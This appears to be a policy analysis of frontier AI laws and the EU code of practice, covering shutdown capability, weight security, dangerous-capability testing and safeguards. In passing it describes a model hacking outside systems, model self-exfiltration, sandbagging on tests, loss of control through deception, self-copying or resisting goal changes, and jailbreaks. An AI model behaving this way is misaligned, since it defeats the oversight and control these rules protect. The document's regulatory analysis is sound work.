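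Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a House bill in July that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

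### Shutting down a model on several clouds

Suppose a developer runs its model on servers rented from three cloud providers and also hosts customised versions for some customers. It is training a successor in its own data centre. A bank has licensed a copy of the weights and runs it on its own machines, and a thief has another copy. The developer discovers that the model has been breaking into outside computer systems while carrying out customers' tasks, and decides to shut it down.

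| What is running | Did SB 1047 require the developer to be able to stop it? | Did it require the cloud company to be able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model on three rented clouds | Yes | Yes, where the cloud was a computing cluster and the developer used enough computing power there |
| Customised versions hosted by the developer | Yes, although the wording may have left out cheaply fine-tuned copies | Yes, on the same conditions |
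| The successor, in training in the developer's data centre | Yes, if it was large enough to be a covered model | No, because there was no cloud customer |
| The bank's licensed copy | Only if the developer controlled it | No, because the bank used its own machines |
| The stolen copy | No | Only if the thief rented enough computing power on a computing cluster |

To shut a model down, a developer has to know where all its copies of the model are. SB 1047 did not explicitly require a register of them, but a developer without one could hardly have shown that it was able to stop them all. Appendix 4 of the EU code lists such a register as a security safeguard, and it would help here, at least for weights the developer has not released.

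The developer then blocks new requests and stops the programs running the model. It has to do this on all three clouds at nearly the same time and turn off any automatic recovery, because services spread across several clouds often restart failed servers or redirect customers to another provider. Otherwise, shutting down one cloud might move the work to the other two. If the developer's administrator accounts stopped working, each cloud company could cut off the machines itself, which is the most practical reason for giving providers a separate shutdown duty.

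SB 1047 required developers to be able to stop the training of "a covered model", but it did not specify whether a developer that shut down one model also had to stop its others, including a successor still in training. Stopping the successor would be sensible if both models had the same fault, but otherwise the developer would lose time and money without making anyone safer.

Whether the bank's copy counts depends on the meaning of "controlled", which the bill did not define. If the software needs a new digital key from the developer every day, the developer can stop the copy by withholding the key, and a court would probably have found that the developer controlled it. If the developer has only a contractual right to tell the bank to stop, the bank still has to act, and a finding of control is much less certain. The early June draft would have counted the copy if the bank had kept it on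 a large commercial cluster, whatever the contract said.

Timing is also a difficulty, because SB 1047 required the shutdown capability before training began, when the developer might not yet have chosen its clouds or signed a contract with the bank. The bill also required the developer to re-evaluate its capabilities every year, but a developer that added a fourth cloud would have needed to extend its shutdown procedure before the next review. The bill did not require the developer to rehearse the procedure.

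If a power company is using a model when the developer shuts it down, the developer could move the company to an older model that does not share the fault and is not a derivative of the one being shut down. The House bill would let the government require a move to a backup or earlier version, according to Anadolu. SB 1047 left this to the developer's judgment under its critical infrastructure clause.

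A model that has broken into other computers may have left programs there that keep running after every copy of the model has stopped. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered only the model and its derivatives, so a developer could have met it without finding or removing those programs.

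## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer cannot shut down a stolen copy of its model, so it has to prevent the theft. A thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate that the computing power to process about 750 words with a model of this kind costs less than half a cent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

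RAND also listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. Good protection against one method does little against another, so it is hard to write a short legal rule on security. SB 1047 left the details to developers and courts, and the current state laws leave them to developers. Only the EU code lists specific defences.

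### The security clauses in California and New York

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers, before training began, to have reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe changes to it after training. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

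The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by several means, including computer networks, physical access and deception. Such an adversary typically tries to establish itself in an organisation's computer systems and spread through them, so that it can steal information or disrupt important work, either immediately or later. Foreign intelligence services are the usual example. Such a service might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to enter the network, and stay hidden until it found the weights. According to RAND, most of these intruders go undiscovered for years.

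Naming such attackers in the bill would have made it difficult for a developer to argue that private companies aren't expected to resist spies. However, the bill could not have required developers to prevent every theft. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A theft alone would therefore not have proved a violation. The attorney general would have had to show that the protections were unreasonable for a model with those risks. The bill directed developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a court would probably have looked at the same material.

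The fine for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the market cost of the computing power used in training. Given the bill's cost threshold, the maximum for a newly trained model would have been more than $10 million. The harms that could lead to such a fine included theft of property. If a court accepted that model weights were property, a developer whose weak security let a thief take them might have been fined before anyone was hurt.

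Like SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The New York Act does not define "unreleased", but the natural meaning is that the developer has not made the weights available for download. The weights of a chatbot that millions of people use would still be unreleased if they stayed on the company's servers.

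The phrase "internal or external parties" means a protocol has to address dishonest employees as well as hackers, but it does not specify how skilled an attacker the developer should prepare for. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act required the protocol to reduce the risk of critical harm, and a developer whose weights were easy to steal would have struggled to show that its protocol did so.

Published descriptions of a developer's security can also help attackers, so New York lets developers redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity, if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. This rule is sensible, but it makes protocols harder to compare, because a reader may learn that a company has "strict access controls" but not how many people can copy the weights.

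### The safeguards in Appendix 4

Signatories to the EU code first write a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers they intend to stop. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the safety and security chapter, Measure 6.1 requires the goal to cover outsiders who do not act for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". Signatories must also consider their models' current and expected capabilities. They then adopt the safeguards in Appendix 4, which lists one or more for each of 25 objectives in five groups.

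**Network access.** The first group covers ordinary office security, because attackers often reach the weights through an employee's computer. It includes multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, a ban or limit on sharing accounts, and "zero trust" architecture, in which the system checks each request for access, even from inside the company's network. Signatories also filter emails for phishing, set rules for removable media such as USB drives, and install software updates regularly. These steps matter because, in one of RAND's examples, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. In another, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

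**Stored copies.** For weights the company has not released, the second group first requires the secure register of stored copies. Without it, a company might guard its main servers but forget a copy that a researcher made for an experiment. Devices that store the weights must also raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a machine the company does not manage.

The weights should stay encrypted in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, which makes it impractical for an attacker to find the key by trying every possibility. The company keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold them securely, since encryption gives little protection if the key is stored beside the weights. The company decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. These measures also include restricted entry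 to data centres and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

A model cannot run while its weights are fully encrypted, so an intruder who controls the machine might read them during use. Confidential computing reduces this risk by processing the decrypted weights in a protected part of the chip that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. The chip can also prove to an outside system which software it is running, and the company can withhold the decryption key until it has that proof. Appendix 4 calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate". Many of RAND's experts considered it an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND described it as not yet ready for production use.

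**Interfaces.** Researchers and programs need to use the weights, but few need to copy them. The third group therefore restricts the software they use to access the weights. The company authorises only the people and programs that need access, and checks the list at least every six months. It reviews the software for flaws and leaks, and can limit how much data comes out. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and an interface releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying them through it would take more than five years.

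The company must also limit how many people can access the weights without going through these protected interfaces, but Appendix 4 sets no maximum. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting output, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

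**Insider threats, including from the model.** The fourth group requires background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. It also requires the company to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and to check training data for signs of tampering.

The same group treats the model itself as a possible insider. A model that can write and run programs might copy its own weights to an outside computer, termed "self-exfiltration" in the code. Signatories reduce this risk with sandboxes, closed environments such as virtual machines that separate the model's programs from the rest of the system. A program inside a sandbox could still send the weights out if it had access to both the stored weights and the internet.

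**Checks on security.** The last group of measures tests whether the others work. It includes attacks by authorised testers, rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, tests of employees' integrity, and a security team that responds to alerts. It also includes regular reviews by independent outsiders, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that considers its own team competent could argue that it needs no outside review. As far as confidentiality allows, signatories include any available report from such a review in the Model Report, their account to the AI Office of a model's risks and safeguards.

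### Substitutes, phasing in and weaker models

The code allows a company to replace a listed safeguard with an equivalent one for reasons such as its organisation and digital infrastructure. For example, Appendix 4 lists 802.1x authentication, a standard for checking devices before they join a network. A company whose staff all work remotely may have no office network to protect. It could instead check the device and its user each time someone opens a company application, which also aims to prevent unauthorised access.

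The signatory must use its Model Report to justify each substitute and explain how its safeguards as a whole meet the Security Goal. The justifications give the AI Office something specific to examine, and allowing substitutes lets a company adopt better technology without waiting for an amendment to the code. However, some objectives are broad. A company might claim that a written ban on copying weights prevents "unauthorised copying", although a determined thief would ignore the ban. The AI Office should reject that claim, but it would need staff who understand the system well enough to explain why.

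Several safeguards are also required only "as appropriate", namely encryption, confidential computing, outside reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for finding flaws. A company might therefore argue that one of these is inappropriate in its circumstances, and that it owes no substitute because omitting the safeguard does not depart from the list.

Measure 6.2 lets signatories phase in the required safeguards as a model's capabilities grow. A model early in training may be able to do very little, so a thief would gain less from stealing it than from stealing the finished version. Phasing in safeguards is risky if capabilities rise faster than the company expects, or if a safeguard takes longer to build than the model takes to train. RAND warns that some of the strongest protections, which involve redesigning data centres, could take years. A company that waits for a dangerous test result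 before starting on them may have to stop work on the model or continue without adequate protection.

The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a criminal would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The exemption does not specify how to compare two models with different strengths. A company's model might be worse than a downloadable one at mathematics and translation but better at designing viruses, and a thief interested in viruses would still want it. The sensible reading is that the downloadable model must be at least as capable in every area that matters for systemic risk, though the text does not state this explicitly.

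The exemption also applies to more models whenever someone publishes a more capable one. A signatory could then stop applying the code's security measures to an older model, although it would probably still guard the weights for commercial reasons. If a model is not exempt, the signatory must protect its weights until it makes them publicly available for download or securely deletes them.

### The RAND levels and the drafts of the EU code

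RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably withstand. It suggests safeguards for each level, including all those from the levels below. Many of the safeguards in Appendix 4 are also among RAND's, as the table shows.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Appendix 4 safeguards that RAND introduces at roughly this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication; basic encryption of weights |
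| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Monitoring of copies; encryption in transit; rewards for finding flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | 802.1x authentication; frequent searches of data centres; restricted interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Confidential computing; tests of employees' integrity |
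| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | None |

The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels. Some thought the safeguards for SL3 were slightly too strict, and others slightly too weak. They disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some believed SL3's safeguards would be enough against any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

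The EU code went through three drafts before the final version. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) opens with the chairs' warning that unchanged text was not necessarily final, since they might not have dealt with it yet. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). By then the chairs had received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They had dropped the code's performance indicators and tightened the commitments on reporting instead.

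Commitment II.7 of the European Commission's third draft did set a RAND level as the minimum. Signatories would have had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and achieve higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as the detailed measures specified. The draft described the attackers as "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders. Besides the weights, it covered training data, training code and "algorithmic insights", the technical ideas that would help a rival build a similar model.

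The final code, published that July, replaced the fixed level with a Security Goal that each signatory sets for itself. It now cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a signatory might compare its safeguards with in the Model Report. It describes attackers outside the company only as "non-state external threats" and does not mention their resources or motivation. The third draft called for "state-of-the-art" security, but the final code commits signatories to an "adequate" level. That commitment refers to models and their physical infrastructure, and neither it nor Appendix 4 mentions algorithmic insights or training code.

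These changes weakened the code by removing a common minimum. One signatory may prepare for a large criminal gang and another for a foreign intelligence service, and both can meet the goals they set. Signatories must still reduce the risk from theft to an acceptable level, so the AI Office could object to a goal that is too low. But it would have to base its objection on that company's particular risks, whereas under the third draft it could have started from SL3.

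There was also a good argument against writing SL3 into the code. RAND described its sets of safeguards as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected them to need correction over time. The drafters' principles favoured recognising alternatives that were as safe and less burdensome. But the words "or equivalent" already allowed for such alternatives, so the drafters could have kept SL3 as the minimum and still let companies choose how to meet it.

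Appendix 4 does not make up for the missing level. It includes some SL4 safeguards but omits several that RAND includes in SL3, such as two independent layers of security, decoy systems that reveal intruders, and approval by more than one person for sensitive access. A company could therefore adopt everything in Appendix 4 and still fall short of what RAND suggests for stopping a criminal syndicate.

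### Weights stored unencrypted on one server

Suppose a large developer has trained a model more capable than any the public can download. It keeps the only stored copy of the weights unencrypted on one server in an ordinary data centre. A technician could remove the disks and read the weights on another machine, and an intruder with an administrator's password could log in and copy them.

| Instrument | Is the storage itself a violation? | What could change the answer |
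|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably, because the protections are not reasonable for such a model | Other strong protections, such as disconnecting and guarding the server |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Arguably, because the protocol had to specify protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm | Other protections that would reduce that risk |
| SB 53 | No, if the protocol describes the company's approach honestly | A promise in the protocol to encrypt the weights |
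| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | No, if the protocol describes the practice honestly and in detail | A promise to encrypt the weights, or a description that is too vague |
| EU code | Yes, unless the company has an adequate substitute | A substitute that prevents unauthorised access to the stored weights |

SB 1047 did not mention encryption, so to fault a developer for leaving its weights unencrypted, the attorney general would have had to show that a reasonable developer would encrypt them. RAND's report would have been strong evidence, because it recommends at least basic encryption at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. A password and an ordinary data centre would hardly be appropriate protection against an advanced persistent threat. The developer's best defence would have been that it kept only one copy, which is easier to guard. This defence would have been stronger if the server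 had also been disconnected from the internet and locked in a guarded room.

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, whether the storage is lawful depends on what the company has published. If its protocol promises encryption, the company has broken its own protocol and probably made a false statement. If the protocol discloses that the server is unencrypted, the storage is lawful, although the disclosure would embarrass the company and attract thieves. The company would have good grounds to redact that passage to protect its cybersecurity. The public might then never learn about the server, so embarrassment would not lead the company to improve it.

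A signatory to the EU Code of Practice that stored its model weights unencrypted would depart from the encryption safeguard in Appendix 4. It could try to justify a substitute, such as a disconnected server in a vault that nobody may enter alone. This might prevent unauthorised access to the stored weights, but the company would have to load them onto other machines to offer the model to customers, and would need to protect them during the transfer. A password alone would not be enough, and the words "as appropriate" would be a weak justification for leaving such a capable model unencrypted. If the model were less capable than one the public could download, it would be exempt, and storing it this way would not breach the commitment.

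The AI Office might not learn about the server until it has held the finished weights for months. The signatory describes its security measures in the Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, and the interim version does not have to describe security.

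## Testing for dangerous capabilities and the rule against unsafe release

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to test it for dangerous capabilities and hold it back if the results are too worrying. A law could require either of these without the other. If it required only tests, a developer could discover a danger, record it and release the model anyway. If it only banned dangerous releases, a developer might avoid testing thoroughly, because a bad result would be evidence against the developer.

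SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to test for dangerous capabilities and barred them from releasing unsafe models. Signatories to the EU code accept both duties. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead require large developers to describe how they test their models and decide whether to release them.

### Tests, records and the release ban in SB 1047

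Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The California Legislature applied the same duty to a developer's own use of the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. For example, a company could not have let its engineers use a model it had not assessed to write software.

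The developer chose the tests, but it had to set out its testing procedure in its safety protocol before training began. It then had to record the tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. To repeat a test of hacking skills, for example, a third party would need to know the tasks, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The developer did not have to publish these records, but it had to keep them for as long as the model was available plus five years.

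The release ban applied "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The assessment covered the model's capabilities, but the ban depended on the risk that remained with safeguards in place. A developer could therefore still have sold a model capable of helping to design a pathogen if its safeguards reliably kept customers from getting that help. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a court would probably have weighed the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of preventing it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model did not count.

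The developer could release a model without any agency's approval. It had up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to send the attorney general a statement that included the outcome of its assessment, so a model could have been on the market for a month before the state learned the test results. If the attorney general then thought the risk unreasonable, he or she could have asked a court for an injunction.

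### From excluding danger to taking reasonable care

Earlier drafts of the bill focused on "hazardous capabilities". In April 2024, the California Legislature defined these as abilities that could help someone cause harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon attack, that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

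Under that draft, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications to the model. A developer that couldn't meet this standard could still train and release the model, but it had to fulfil all the bill's duties, including not starting training or releasing the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

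A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected the new model to be weaker than one that was already exempt, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called this reasonable because only developers of the most powerful models would have to argue for their models' safety from scratch. Developers that could not claim the exemption before training had to test the finished model first. Developers made these claims under penalty of perjury. However, the draft excused a good-faith mistake about an exemption claimed before training if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

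This standard is hard to meet because tests are much better at finding a capability than at ruling one out. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, it may be unable to, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. On 5 June the California Legislature changed the wording, so that a developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported the change alongside a new cost threshold that excluded smaller models from the bill.

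The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed removing the exemption, which would subject every covered model to the full duties. By July, according to Foley & Lardner, the developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without the exemption, a developer had no reason to prove that a capability was absent, but it still had to show that its precautions would work.

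The last change came in the 15 August amendments, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", as Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* records. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes reasonable care as a well-established standard in common law, which judges develop through their decisions. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

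Reasonable assurance depends on what a developer can show about its model, while reasonable care depends on how the developer behaved. A company that runs every test experts recommend and gets inconclusive results cannot give much assurance that its model is safe, but it may well have tested the model with reasonable care. The August standard of reasonable care was therefore fairer to developers while testing methods were immature, but it left the public with more of the risk from dangers that tests could not yet detect.

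The release ban limited the effect of this change because it applied whenever there was an unreasonable risk and did not mention care. A careful company with inconclusive results might therefore still have had to wait. In practice, courts might not have separated care from unreasonable risk so sharply, since they often judge whether a risk is reasonable by asking what a careful person would do about it.

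In the April and June drafts, the ban covered only commercial, public or widespread use, and only the risk that a person would misuse the model. The final version also covered the developer's own use and harm that the model caused by acting alone. But the legislature dropped the ban on starting to train a model, so a developer could have trained and evaluated a very dangerous model as long as it fulfilled its other duties, such as protecting the weights.

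### New York's release ban and its removal

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed that June, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model where this would lead to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. As in SB 1047, deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as development and evaluation. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be replicated, both while the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

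The 2025 version required developers to implement a protocol that described their testing in detail, but it had no separate clause requiring an assessment before release. The tests had to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model. They also had to cover whether the model could escape the control of its developer or user.

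The 2026 amendment to New York's Act removed the release ban. The Act now requires a large developer's protocol to describe how the developer handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the review finds serious problems, the Act does not prevent the developer from releasing the model unless the developer's own protocol does. SB 53 has no release ban either.

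AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the Act as prohibiting deployments that pose a risk of critical harm, but only the version signed in December 2025 contains that ban. The ban may have been in force for about a week in March 2026, because the original Act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law and the governor signed the amendment that removed it on 27 March.

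The amended Act requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deployment now means making the model available to third parties, so the developer does not have to publish these summaries for a model that only it uses. For internal use, the developer sends the state's AI office a summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

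Under the Act's one remaining ban on deployment, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share of the office's costs and filed a current disclosure statement, which covers matters such as its owners, addresses and contact people. A failed safety test makes a release unlawful only if the developer's own protocol gives it that effect.

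### How EU signatories identify and judge risks

In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the EU code, the full risk assessment before release begins with a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The signatory decides which of these are systemic risks from its model, but it must always include the four that the code specifies:

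- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons significantly easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
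- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly through long conversations in which people do not notice the influence.

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and interviews with experts, and tests the model itself. It uses this evidence and the test results to work out how each scenario might unfold and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

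The signatory compares the results with the risk tiers in its safety protocol. All four specified risks must have tiers, but other risks can have different criteria if tiers don't suit them. Tiers must be measurable, so "strong biology capabilities" would not qualify. A company could instead set the tier at the point where beginners using the model complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as beginners using only the internet.

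Measure 4.1 then requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that people manage to bypass. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not set its size. If a tier begins at a 50 per cent success rate, a company whose past tests have missed the true figure by up to ten percentage points might treat a result of 40 per cent as reaching the tier.

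Finally, the signatory decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

The company makes this decision but must defend it in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The report must justify accepting the risk, describe the safety margin, and identify the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These examples let an official check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a badly designed test.

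### Standards for the tests

Appendix 3 of the EU code requires the tests in a full assessment to be statistically sound, reproducible, and close enough to real conditions to be informative. These standards do not apply to the quick checks done during development.

Much of the appendix concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may refuse a dangerous request during a test even though it could answer it. It may also deliberately perform badly when it detects the test, which researchers call sandbagging. To reduce both problems, the Future of Life Institute's edition requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques such as fine-tuning the model, giving it tools, or letting it use more computing power on each answer.

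The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would be. They must also test the model in the way customers will use it. If the company plans to sell it as an agent that can browse the web and run programs, testing it only as a chatbot is not enough. The testers should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals could otherwise hide a dangerous ability.

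The company must also test its safeguards, including against people who try to break them. The more its decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. If a company considers a model acceptable only because a filter blocks questions about pathogens, it needs strong evidence that the filter works and will keep working.

Testers also need enough time. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is a guide, so a company could finish sooner if it could show that the time was adequate, which would be difficult if it had allowed only three days for a new and complicated biology test. SB 1047 had no comparable guide, so a court would have had to decide whether a short testing period was consistent with reasonable care.

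### Similarly safe or safer models

The EU code sets lighter requirements for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model must have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The signatory must have no reasonable grounds to think the earlier model's risks are unacceptable, and must know enough about how that model works. The code assumes that signatories know enough about their own models.

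The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and its scores on relevant benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the older model's. There must also be no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons.

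A qualifying model does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip updating its Model Report every six months. The company still has to assess the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The provision follows similar reasoning to SB 1047's abandoned exemption for weaker models, and it spares developers from repeating expensive work on minor variants. Its weakest point is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, so a gap in its original testing could carry over to its successors.

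### A model that helps a novice seeking a biological weapon

Suppose a large developer has trained a model but not released it. It asks two groups of beginners to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a dangerous virus. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. The group with the model succeeds far more often. The model refuses openly dangerous requests, but testers get around the refusals within a few hours.

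| Instrument | What the developer has to do next | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Take reasonable care to add safeguards, and not use or release the model while the risk is unreasonable | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sued |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Add appropriate safeguards, and not deploy the model while the risk is unreasonable | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sued |
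| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Follow its own protocol, and publish a summary of the results if it releases the model | The developer, under rules it wrote itself |
| EU code | Add safeguards and reassess, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |

Under SB 1047, the developer could hardly have denied that its model was reasonably capable of enabling a critical harm. The second group had internet access and did much worse, which would have weakened any argument that the model only repeated public information. Refusals that fail within hours would be weak evidence of reasonable care. The developer would have had to withhold the model until its safeguards improved, but could have continued to train and evaluate it.

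The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would probably have led to the same result, but the developer would have had another defence. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The test results would help to prove the first and last conditions, but the developer could still have argued that a terrorist attack was a possible but not a probable consequence of the release.

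Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, whether this release is lawful depends on the developer's protocol. If the developer has promised there not to release a model that gives beginners substantial help until the safeguards withstand expert attack, releasing this one would be a violation. If the protocol lets the chief executive weigh the risks against the benefits, the release could be lawful, but the developer would still have to summarise the results honestly.

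The developer might also dispute whether the Act's definition of catastrophic risk applies. The New York State Legislature limits the weapons part of that definition to "expert-level assistance", and the developer could argue that its model only helped beginners perform like competent students. The EU code fits the case better, because its description of weapons risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

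An EU signatory would first check which tier the model had reached and which safeguards that tier required. Because the model's refusals are so easy to bypass, the company could not credibly find the risk acceptable, even before adding a safety margin. It would have to withhold the model or restrict access to it, then strengthen the safeguards and test them again. If it released the model anyway, its Model Report would have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers had drawn out the model's full abilities, which would show the AI Office how much the decision relied on the refusals. Even if the company judged the risk acceptable, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

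## Safeguards in the model and in how it is offered

A developer can sometimes release a model that has dangerous abilities if customers cannot use those abilities. To ensure this, the developer can change what the model learns, block certain requests and answers, or limit who may use the model. Legislators and code drafters have been less willing to prescribe these safeguards than computer security measures. The EU code lists eight kinds as examples, and SB 1047 required "appropriate" safeguards without listing any.

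### The eight examples in the EU code

Measure 5.1 in the Future of Life Institute's edition starts with filtering and cleaning the training data. A developer might remove papers on making viruses more contagious, so the model never learns from them. The code's own example is data that could lead a model to produce an "unfaithful" chain of thought, in which the steps it writes out before answering do not match how it reached the answer. People who check a model for deception need those steps to match. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that finds a gap afterwards cannot easily fix it. Filtering may also remove material that would have made the model useful to medical researchers.

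Input and output filters are separate programs that check requests, answers or both while people use the model. They block those that would help someone make a nerve agent, for example. The developer can update a filter without retraining the model, but the filter doesn't protect copies of the model that run without it.

A developer can also change the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully. Any copy of the weights keeps this behaviour until someone removes it with further training. Users of a hosted model may also find a way to phrase a request so that the model answers anyway, which is known as jailbreaking.

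Staged access limits who can use the model and when. The developer might first offer it only to customers it has vetted, then admit more people as monitoring shows how those customers use it. It might also withhold the weights, at least at first. A vaccine laboratory could get help that an anonymous customer could not.

The developer can also offer tools that help other people reduce the risk. It might supply a filter to companies that build products on its model, or help software maintainers find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar model.

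"High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" would quantify the model's behaviour and support the figure with stronger evidence than a sample of tests. An example would be a mathematical proof that, under stated conditions, the model gives a certain kind of answer less than once in a million uses. Such proofs are feasible for small programs but much harder for a model with billions of weights.

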